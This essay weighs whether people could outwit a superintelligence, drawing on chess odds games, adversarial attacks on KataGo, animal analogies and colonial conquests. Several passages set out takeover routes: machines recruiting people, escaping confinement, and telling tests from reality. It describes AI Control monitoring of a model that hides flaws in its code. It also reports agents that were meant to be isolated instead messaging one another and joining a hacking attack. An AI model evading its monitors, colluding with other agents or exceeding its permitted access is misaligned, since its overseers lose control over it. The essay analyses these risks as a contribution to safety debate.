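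An enormous head start doesn't guarantee a win if the weaker side has to move quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. A master would normally resign to another master in that position. International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted time limits, and only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished with a winning score. He had a losing record on his first day, and he said practice against a bot giving full queen odds had helped him a lot.

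Participants found draws much easier to get than wins, because Leela generally allowed the moves to repeat when it was far behind. In Jerusalem, too, the humans won only 16% of the games at rook odds but avoided defeat in 42%. If people in a conflict needed only the equivalent of a draw, they would have better prospects than if they had to win. But a draw in chess ends the game, whereas a machine that failed to defeat people might be able to try again.

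### Where luck decides

Chance limits how often a stronger player can win, however wide the gap in skill. Suppose luck alone settles a tenth of all battles, with each side equally likely to benefit, and the more skilful general wins the rest. The worse general still wins 5% of battles, and would win half if luck settled all of them.

Luck tends to even out, though, when the sides meet repeatedly. Someone with a 40% chance of winning each round has about a 25% chance of winning most of 11 rounds, and only a 2% chance of winning most of 101. In 2017 the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals because the worse player could easily have finished ahead over a single evening.

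A weaker side should therefore prefer one big gamble to a long series of small ones. An army that is losing slowly may do well to attack in a storm. But the stronger side has some control over how much depends on luck. It can wait for better conditions, keep reserves, or refuse a battle whose outcome it can't predict. Chance helps the weaker side most when something forces the stronger side to act once, soon, and without knowing the outcome.

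### The hole in KataGo's game

A weaker player can also win by finding something the stronger player consistently gets wrong. The best example comes from Go, where KataGo, released in 2019, became the strongest program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which teaches a program to beat opponents that play as it does. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

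The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game in a loss for KataGo. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

They trained another attacker against the repaired version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. This attacker coaxed KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't recognise the danger until one move before the capture. The attack worked even when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to in order to beat every human:

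| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching ten million positions per move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Deeper search helped KataGo, but not enough to make it safe.

The attacking program was bad at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. By the Elo formula, a 97% win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which beats the best professionals. A single rating per player can't describe three opponents who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that games like Go become less circular as players get stronger, but their own result shows that a very strong program can still be part of such a circle.

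People could use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the ring himself. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

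KataGo's developers responded by having it practise from positions in which a ring was already forming. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a newer version of KataGo. After further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued practice from known positions. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The third was a program with a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the way KataGo's network processes the board. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defence.

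| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known positions, late 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. To a person, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to deal with, but the defended programs hadn't learned the general pattern. One attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, which brought a dead group back to life. That attacker won 91% of games against the late-2023 version at a lower level of search.

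The defences did make attacks require more computing power, and one new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Blocking a known attack took much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust Go program, but none of their defences made a program as hard to fool in this way as a human player.

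So a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can reliably exploit. This is the best experimental evidence against premise 3, the claim that a wide enough gap in intelligence decides a conflict. But the success depended on conditions that strongly favor an attacker. KataGo couldn't learn from one game to the next, so it lost to the same trap hundreds of times, whereas a professional would have become suspicious after losing a few groups in the same odd way. KataGo also can only play Go, and a system that could reason about its opponent's intentions might recognize that a strange plan must have a purpose.

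People also needed a machine's help to find the ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until another program found it by playing enormous numbers of games. A person then copied that program. Less demanding methods now exist, such as MADRID, which, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), doesn't require training an attacker to find positions that a program misplays. To outwit a superintelligence through its blind spots, humans would probably need other AI systems to look for those blind spots.

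### The contest people would be in

People would begin a conflict with a superintelligence holding nearly all the resources. They own the data centers and run the power stations, factories and armies. This is a much bigger advantage than starting a chess game a rook ahead, but it is less secure, because a machine could buy equipment, break into computers or persuade people to help it. In this respect, a real conflict is more like shogi, where a captured piece joins the player who took it. People may also give away part of their lead before any conflict starts, by letting AI systems run more of the economy.

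A material advantage doesn't always win wars between people either. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found in 2001 that the weaker side had won almost 30% of the wars since 1800 in which its enemy was at least five times as strong in population and military power. Many of the stronger sides gave up because they had little at stake, which wouldn't be true of people fighting for survival. Speed would be a bigger problem. If a machine thought thousands of times faster than people, every decision would be like a move in a blitz game, and the chess results suggest that a head start loses much of its value in blitz. People would get more time only where the machine had to wait for something, such as a delivery or an experiment.

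The number of attempts could favour either side. Pelrine could lose to KataGo as often as he liked while he learned, but people who lost a conflict with a superintelligence might not get another chance. A machine might survive a failed attack and try again, or other machines might try later. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of seven succeeded. But people could learn from each failure and block that method the next time.

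People can make the best use of many attempts before a conflict starts. Developers have copies of their own systems and can test them against attackers millions of times, much as the Go researchers did. This would work only if the system behaved in tests as it would in a real conflict, and a capable system might tell the two apart. A machine could also use the Go researchers' method against us. People have blind spots too, as any successful fraud shows, and we can't retrain our brains in a few weeks to remove them.

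Some parts of the contest might have a low ceiling. A computer without power does nothing, however intelligent the program stored on it, so a person who controls the only power switch would be in nearly as strong a position as the child playing noughts and crosses. But it is hard to keep the contest that simple, because the person has to know when to use the switch and be willing to, and the program must not have copied itself to another computer. The program might also be able to influence the person, even if it couldn't get around the switch.

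The rules of noughts and crosses and chess define every possible move, so players don't have to worry about a kind of move the rules don't include. Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with a move that no such rules would cover. While Humman is explaining that machines will always need people like him, two flying robots the size of mosquitoes land on his neck and Tessa's and kill them both. The story doesn't explain how anyone built the robots, so it isn't evidence that a machine could. But a real conflict would have no complete list of moves, which would usually benefit the side that could explore more possibilities.

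A move can surprise an opponent who has already considered and dismissed it. During the Second World War, German naval officers investigated several times whether the Allies were reading messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. They decided that the cipher was secure, partly because they underestimated how much work their opponents could do with machines, and blamed their losses on spies, radar and other causes.

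Open rules give people more moves as well. People can cut off power to a whole region, set one AI system to watch another, or stop using a technology that has become too risky. Most of these moves work better early, while the machine still depends on equipment that people control.

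## Where the turtle comparison holds and where it fails

The turtle comparison has no known author. It is one of several that put people in the position of a less intelligent animal, and writers have chosen different animals to make different points. One of the older versions comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who told Omni magazine that he pictured a time when we would be to robots what dogs are to humans. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents this as an image of companionship and loyalty.

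The best-known of these animal comparisons is with the gorilla. Bostrom used it in a 2015 interview with the American radio network NPR, according to Brock, and Russell later gave the worry its usual name, the gorilla problem. Campanella (2024) explains in Project Syndicate that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas happened to give rise to the line that led to humans. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans now dominate the world and gorillas have been pushed to its margins. People who build a smarter system would be creating their rival deliberately rather than by accident.

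Other writers prefer ants. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, compares asking what a superintelligent AI might do with asking an ant to predict human behaviour. In his view, humans always find a way to win from an ant's perspective, even when the ants vastly outnumber them, as IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* reports. Yudkowsky uses ants to make a point about motives. People who put up a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants, he says in an interview quoted by Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*

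In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) starts from his pet rabbit, which bit his finger by accident. A tiger making the same mistake would have killed him. He writes that people keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, and that until now they have never had to apply that rule to intelligence.

### The comparison as an argument

An argument from analogy infers something about an unfamiliar case from a familiar one that resembles it. In this case it runs as follows.

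1. In a conflict between turtles and people, the people are far more intelligent, and the turtles cannot understand what they are doing.
2. The turtles do not outwit the people.
3. In a conflict between people and a superintelligence, the machine would be far more intelligent, and people could not understand what it was doing.
4. So people would probably not outwit the machine.

The argument is only as strong as the link between the shared features and the outcome. Brock objects that the animals illustrate the claim but aren't evidence for it. That objection applies to step 3 in particular, because nobody has observed such a machine and because premise 4 was supposed to prove that the gap is as wide as the turtle's.

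Comparing ants with gorillas also gives a reason to doubt that the size of the intelligence gap explains the outcome. An ant's brain has about 250,000 neurons, a gorilla's about 33 billion and a human's 86 billion. Yet there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants and only a few hundred thousand gorillas. Ants are tiny, breed quickly, live almost everywhere and seldom have anything people want. Their success shouldn't reassure us, because we are much more like gorillas in being large and slow to breed, and in using resources, such as land and energy, that a machine might use.

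### Moves the weaker side cannot list

The comparison is right that the weaker side can't list the stronger side's options. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer expects a superintelligence to have options that people "could not have dreamed of". Nobody can describe such an option directly, but what people have done to animals provides indirect examples.

The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle, where the maggots eat living flesh. In the 1950s American scientists began breeding the flies in factories, sterilising the males with radiation and releasing them from aircraft. A female screwworm usually mates only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Suppose a region has a million wild females and a million wild males, the population would normally grow fivefold each generation, and the scientists release nine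 million sterile males each time:

| Generation | Wild females | Matings with a fertile male |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 9,480 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0 | – |

The flies in this model die out without being attacked, because they keep mating as they always have. Watching for predators or avoiding poison would not help them. The real campaign took decades, but it cleared the fly from the United States and eventually from everywhere north of Panama.

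If a machine is far smarter than we are, our failure to see how it could beat us is only weak evidence that it can't. Suppose there is an even chance that the machine has a winning move, and a team of experts looks for one and finds nothing. If the team would find 90% of such moves, its failure lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 9%. If the machine is so far ahead that the team would find only 5% of them, the chance falls only to 49%.

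But the chance never rises above 50% in either case. Our inability to list a machine's options is not evidence that it has a good one. In noughts and crosses, for example, it wouldn't have a good option.

### The opponent is a civilisation

When a lorry kills a turtle, no other turtle learns about lorries. People have language, science and institutions, so people everywhere can learn from a loss in one place. If human births fell by half in every generation, people would notice within years and start looking for the cause.

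People have dealt with threats that no one could have discovered alone, without instruments or earlier research. In 1974 two chemists worked out that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. The agreement came 13 years after the chemists' finding, even though the gases could not try to avoid detection, as a far smarter system might.

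Human brains have been about their present size for 300,000 years, but for most of that time gorillas had little to fear from us. An unarmed person would still lose a fight with one. People came to dominate other animals after accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations. In each of the animal comparisons, one side has a growing stock of shared knowledge and the other has almost none, whereas both sides would have such knowledge in a conflict between people and a machine.

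Proponents reply that the machine's side would be a civilisation too. According to a review in The Spectator, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes "a civilization of immortal Einsteins" working in perfect harmony. Tegmark described to CBS News a cluster of AIs that would outthink all of us together. Such a machine would already have read most of what people have published. It could also think much faster than we do, so its stock of knowledge might grow faster than ours.

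This is a good reply to anyone who expects science to guarantee a human victory, but it does not show that people would be in the turtle's position. People would know that they had an opponent, could share what they learned about it, and could try a different defence if the first one failed. The reply also assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly. A million copies of one program may cooperate more easily than a million people do, but nobody has shown that they would never disagree or divide the work badly.

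### The turtles did not build us

Turtles had no influence over what people became, but AI developers choose whether to build a system, what it learns from, what its training rewards and what equipment it can control.

This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, but it affects whether there is a conflict more than who would win one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, suggests building something like maternal instincts into machines, so that they value people as a mother values her child. A baby is far less capable than its mother but does well because she wants it to. Rafizadeh cites Hinton's proposal approvingly in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* He also wonders whether very high intelligence might favour kindness by itself, and says that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the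 kindest. Even if he is right about people, they all inherited social feelings from the same ancestors, so the pattern is weak evidence about a machine that didn't.

Building a system gives people control over it only if they know what their choices will produce. Leahy says that developers often discover what a new model can do only after releasing it, and that nobody knows how to reliably give AI safe motivations. In a Guardian article reposted on Slashdot (2019), the investor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn compares a superintelligence confined by people to a person who wakes up in a prison built by blind five-year-olds. The builders are the weaker side in this comparison. The children could put the walls wherever they chose, but they didn't know what an adult could do to those walls.

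Conitzer goes further by assuming that the builders succeed. His seven short imaginary memoirs describe humans who faithfully do what ants have somehow got them to do. In the first, they build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease, so they can do nothing when colonies start to die. In the second, the ants have made killing anteaters satisfying, so the humans set up enormous farms to raise anteaters, which they release next to the colonies and then kill. In later memoirs, the humans are allowed only to answer the ants' questions, or only to take actions an ant would recognise, which rules out using an antifungal drug. In the last, a council debates what ants would want if they could understand spaceflight, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light.

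Conitzer concludes that there may be no fully satisfactory way for ants to direct humans, because the ants' concepts don't cover most of what humans could do. His memoirs are less alarming as evidence about survival. The anteater farms are the only outcome he describes as worse, for the ants, than having no humans at all. In several of the others, the ants die of a fungus that would have killed them anyway. Missing a cure is a real loss, but the humans did not turn on them. Conitzer mentions that people might settle for some of these outcomes. He also sets aside whether anyone could build such obedient helpers, the question that worries Leahy and Tallinn.

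### Whether people could understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that any mind could be to us as we are to animals. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He draws on Turing's discovery that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a program's instructions too. On Deutsch's view, a superintelligence could therefore think faster and remember more than we do, but it could not have thoughts that we could never understand. If he is right, the comparison fails, because no turtle could ever understand a lorry.

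But time and memory are enormous exceptions. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 years for a billion steps. A single H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations in a second, which would take the same person 32 million years. Writing down a billion intermediate results, at 500 to a page, would fill two million pages. And a person who followed every step might still not understand what the calculation was for, just as someone can add up a column of figures without knowing what they represent.

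Deutsch's claim is about understanding rather than following steps, and he expects good explanations to be far shorter than the calculations behind them. This is often true. A chess player can learn in a minute why a program's move won, even if the program examined millions of positions to find it, but by then the player has lost the game. In a conflict with a machine, people would need to understand its plan in time to stop it, which matters more than whether they could understand it eventually.

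Conitzer also doubts the claim of principle. He says people could weigh in usefully on a superintelligence's decisions only if they were able to learn everything significant, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. His example is quantum physics, which still defies intuition a century after physicists developed it. But engineers use quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips whether or not they find it intuitive, so people may not need to picture how something works to predict it and defend against it.

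Deutsch also argues that people who need more speed and memory can get both from computers. In a conflict with a machine, they would therefore be relying on other machines.

### Help from earlier machines

If AI stays near the human level for some years, which is still in dispute, people, unlike turtles, will have help when they face a superintelligence. They will have had time to put millions of capable systems to work defending computer networks, examining new models and searching for the kind of flaw that made KataGo lose games.

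The record in Go suggests that helpers would be more useful as allies than as teachers. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950, and found that the professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive player who trains with these programs, thinks the same data point to a minimal effect on human performance (*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, 2025). Neither claims that professionals have caught up with the programs. To match a stronger program, people would have to let another program choose the moves.

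They would then have to trust it. Craig Kaplan, who has designed AI systems since the 1980s, wants to build networks of AIs that check each other's work faster than people can think. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, he tells Shapira that he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% and thinks such networks could bring it below 0.01%.

That thousandfold reduction depends on whether the checkers fail independently. Suppose five AIs examine a dangerous plan and each has a 10% chance of missing the problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. But if there is also a 2% chance that they share a fault, perhaps from training on similar data, all five will miss it about one time in 50. Adding more checkers hardly changes this. To catch all but one in a thousand dangerous plans, the chance of a shared fault would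 have to be below 0.1%.

The checkers might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to check, a possibility Shapira raises with Kaplan. There is already some evidence on this from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident shows that keeping copies of a system apart is harder than it sounds, but not that AI checkers would fail, since nobody had asked these agents to police one another.

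A less intelligent helper may be easier to trust. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a model that might deliberately hide flaws in its code. They used GPT-3.5, which was worse at programming, to pick out suspicious programs, and people checked a small number of them. This caught flaws more reliably than simpler methods did, but the gap in ability between the two models was modest. Conitzer warns that an AI somewhat below superintelligence would probably be "similarly in the dark as we are" about how things look to a superintelligent one, though he thinks people might still benefit from its help.

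### Cats, emus and fire ants

In his sceptical talk on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski uses animal comparisons to argue that greater intelligence does not guarantee control. He says Stephen Hawking could have studied cats for his whole career and still not have talked one into a carrier. Einstein could have used force, but that has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might have resisted him quite well. Cegłowski also doubts that a machine far more intelligent than us could think like a human, any more than we can think like a cat.

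*AGI Analogies* uses cats to argue the opposite of Cegłowski's point, that a machine would manipulate us as easily as we manipulate them. Both arguments are partly right. Nobody can persuade a cat with words, but most owners can get one into a carrier by leaving food inside, and Hawking could have asked an assistant to help. A machine would have an easier time with people than Hawking with his cat, because it would have learned from our writing and could talk to us and pay us. Cegłowski's point holds for a machine with no body and no helpers, since it would have to do everything by talking.

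His other example is a comic version of the Emu War, in which Australian troops in trucks with machine guns set out to massacre the country's emus and lost to the birds' guerrilla tactics. The real operation was much smaller. In November 1932 Major G. P. W. Meredith took two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds to a district of Western Australia where some 20,000 emus were damaging the wheat. The soldiers ambushed about 1,000 birds at a dam, but a gun jammed after about a dozen kills. They mounted a gun on a truck, which couldn't keep up with the birds and bounced too much for the gunner to aim. The army withdrew after a week, came back, and by December claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds.

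That was about 5% of the emus, so the soldiers did fail, but the farmers didn't need them. When the state government offered a bounty in 1934, hunters claimed it more than 57,000 times in six months, and fences later kept many of the birds out. More than a century earlier, settlers had wiped out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island without the army. The mainland emus survived because Australians never tried very hard to wipe them out.

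Fire ants are a better example for Cegłowski, and they also count against Leahy's claim that humans always win. The ants reached Alabama from South America in the first half of the 20th century. For about 20 years from 1957, the American government tried to exterminate them by spreading poison over millions of acres, a campaign the biologist E. O. Wilson called "the Vietnam of entomology". The ants occupied more land at the end than at the beginning.

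The effort was serious this time, but the chemicals also killed fish, birds and native ants that competed with the fire ants, and regulators eventually banned the poisons. People could certainly have killed every fire ant in Alabama if they hadn't minded killing everything else. A machine that didn't eat, breathe or care about wildlife would not have to be so careful, once it no longer needed people to run its power supply.

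Animals seldom thwart people who have both the will and a suitable method. Conservationists in the Galápagos removed more than 140,000 goats from several islands between 1997 and 2006, partly because the goats were eating the plants that giant tortoises depend on. The last goats were the hardest to find, so the hunters fitted captured goats with radio collars and released them. Goats look for company, and the collared ones led the hunters to the herds still in hiding.

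Emus and fire ants have survived human efforts to control them, which suggests that people could survive a conflict with a machine as scattered groups in places it had no reason to visit. But emus have no control over what happens to the wheat belt, and most people would not consider living like that a victory.

### How wide the gap would be

Nobody can measure whether a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above turtles. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to ranking AI models on a single scale by likening them to preschoolers, high-school pupils and so on. The turtle comparison also puts turtles, people and machines on a single scale. If AI abilities are as uneven as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests, a machine could be as far above us at designing molecules as we are above turtles, but only slightly better than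 us at judging a person's character.

A practical test that needs no scale of intelligence is whether the stronger side could explain its winning move to the weaker side afterwards. This is always impossible with turtles, but people can usually understand a chess program's move, although they sometimes need a long time to work out why it was good. Everything AI has done so far seems explainable to people, including the mathematics that no person had managed, since mathematicians can study the proofs. This might not be true of what future systems do.

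Conitzer describes a smaller gap, in which an AI might understand every subject as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough help, people could then still contribute to its decisions. He thinks it is more plausible that AI would have a few vastly superior abilities and otherwise be nothing special. Such a system would not be as far beyond people as people are beyond turtles, but it might still release an organism that killed everyone, even if it couldn't keep itself running for a year afterwards.

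A small advantage can be enough for one kind of creature to replace another that lives in the same way. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel compares a machine that surpasses people at the things people do to an organism outcompeting another for the same niche. He says that even a machine 100 times smarter than a human at all of those things would not worry him, but his own comparison gives more cause for worry. If one type of organism starts at 1% of a population and multiplies 1% faster per generation than the other, it will make up 99% after about 920 generations. For people that would take over 20,000 years, but software can copy itself in minutes if it has the hardware. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. Researchers still disagree about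 why, but the gap between them and modern humans was surely far smaller than the one between people and turtles.

### Conquest as a rival comparison

Human conquests may be a better guide than human conflicts with animals to a conflict with a moderately superior machine. Both sides in a conquest have language, planning and institutions, and the losers are just as intelligent as the winners. Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in 2020 in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, arguing that modest advantages in technology and cunning had let tiny forces take over large regions.

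In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby, had received reports about the Spaniards and did not think they were dangerous. He came into the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them without proper weapons. The Spaniards charged out of the surrounding buildings with horses and guns, killed a great many of the attendants and captured the emperor, without losing a man. Atahualpa could have understood this plan but did not expect it, and a moderately superior machine might beat people in the same way.

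The turtle comparison fits what happened next less well. By 1536 the Incas were besieging the Spaniards in Cusco, rolling boulders onto cavalry in narrow valleys and sometimes riding captured horses. They lost, but held out in the mountains until 1572. In southern Chile the Mapuche adopted the horse, killed a Spanish governor in 1598, drove the settlers out of most of their territory and stayed independent until the 1880s. People who survive the first attack can learn from it, if the stronger side does not improve faster.

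The famous conquests also make such gambles seem to work more often than they did. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same equipment as Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, and only four of them survived. Even Cortés lost hundreds of his men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520. He took the city the following year, after smallpox had killed much of its population, with the help of tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule.

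Disease and allies account for much of the success that Kokotajlo attributes to technology and cunning, though Cortés needed some cunning to win the allies. Since there was no gap in intelligence between the two sides, the conquests are poor evidence that such a gap decides a conflict. They are better evidence that the more numerous side can lose without being stupid. A machine would have to turn its intelligence into advantages like those the Spaniards had, perhaps by designing a disease or recruiting people.

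The British East India Company is a closer match for how a machine might begin. It came to India to trade, with local rulers' permission. At Plassey in 1757, its army of about 3,000, most of them Indian soldiers, defeated a force of perhaps 50,000, largely because it had made a secret deal with one of the enemy's commanders, who held his troops back. By the early 19th century the Company had an army of about 200,000 men, again mostly Indian, and paid for it with Indian taxes. Many Indians could see what was happening, but rulers who feared their neighbours gained by hiring the Company's troops, and soldiers gained by taking its wages.

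The turtle comparison leaves out recruitment, because nobody can bribe a turtle to betray other turtles. Language and institutions let people unite against a machine, but they also let the machine offer some people deals that harm the rest. Depending on recruits is also a weakness. In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the next year the British government took control of India from the Company. A machine that relied on human workers would run the same risk until it had robots to replace them.
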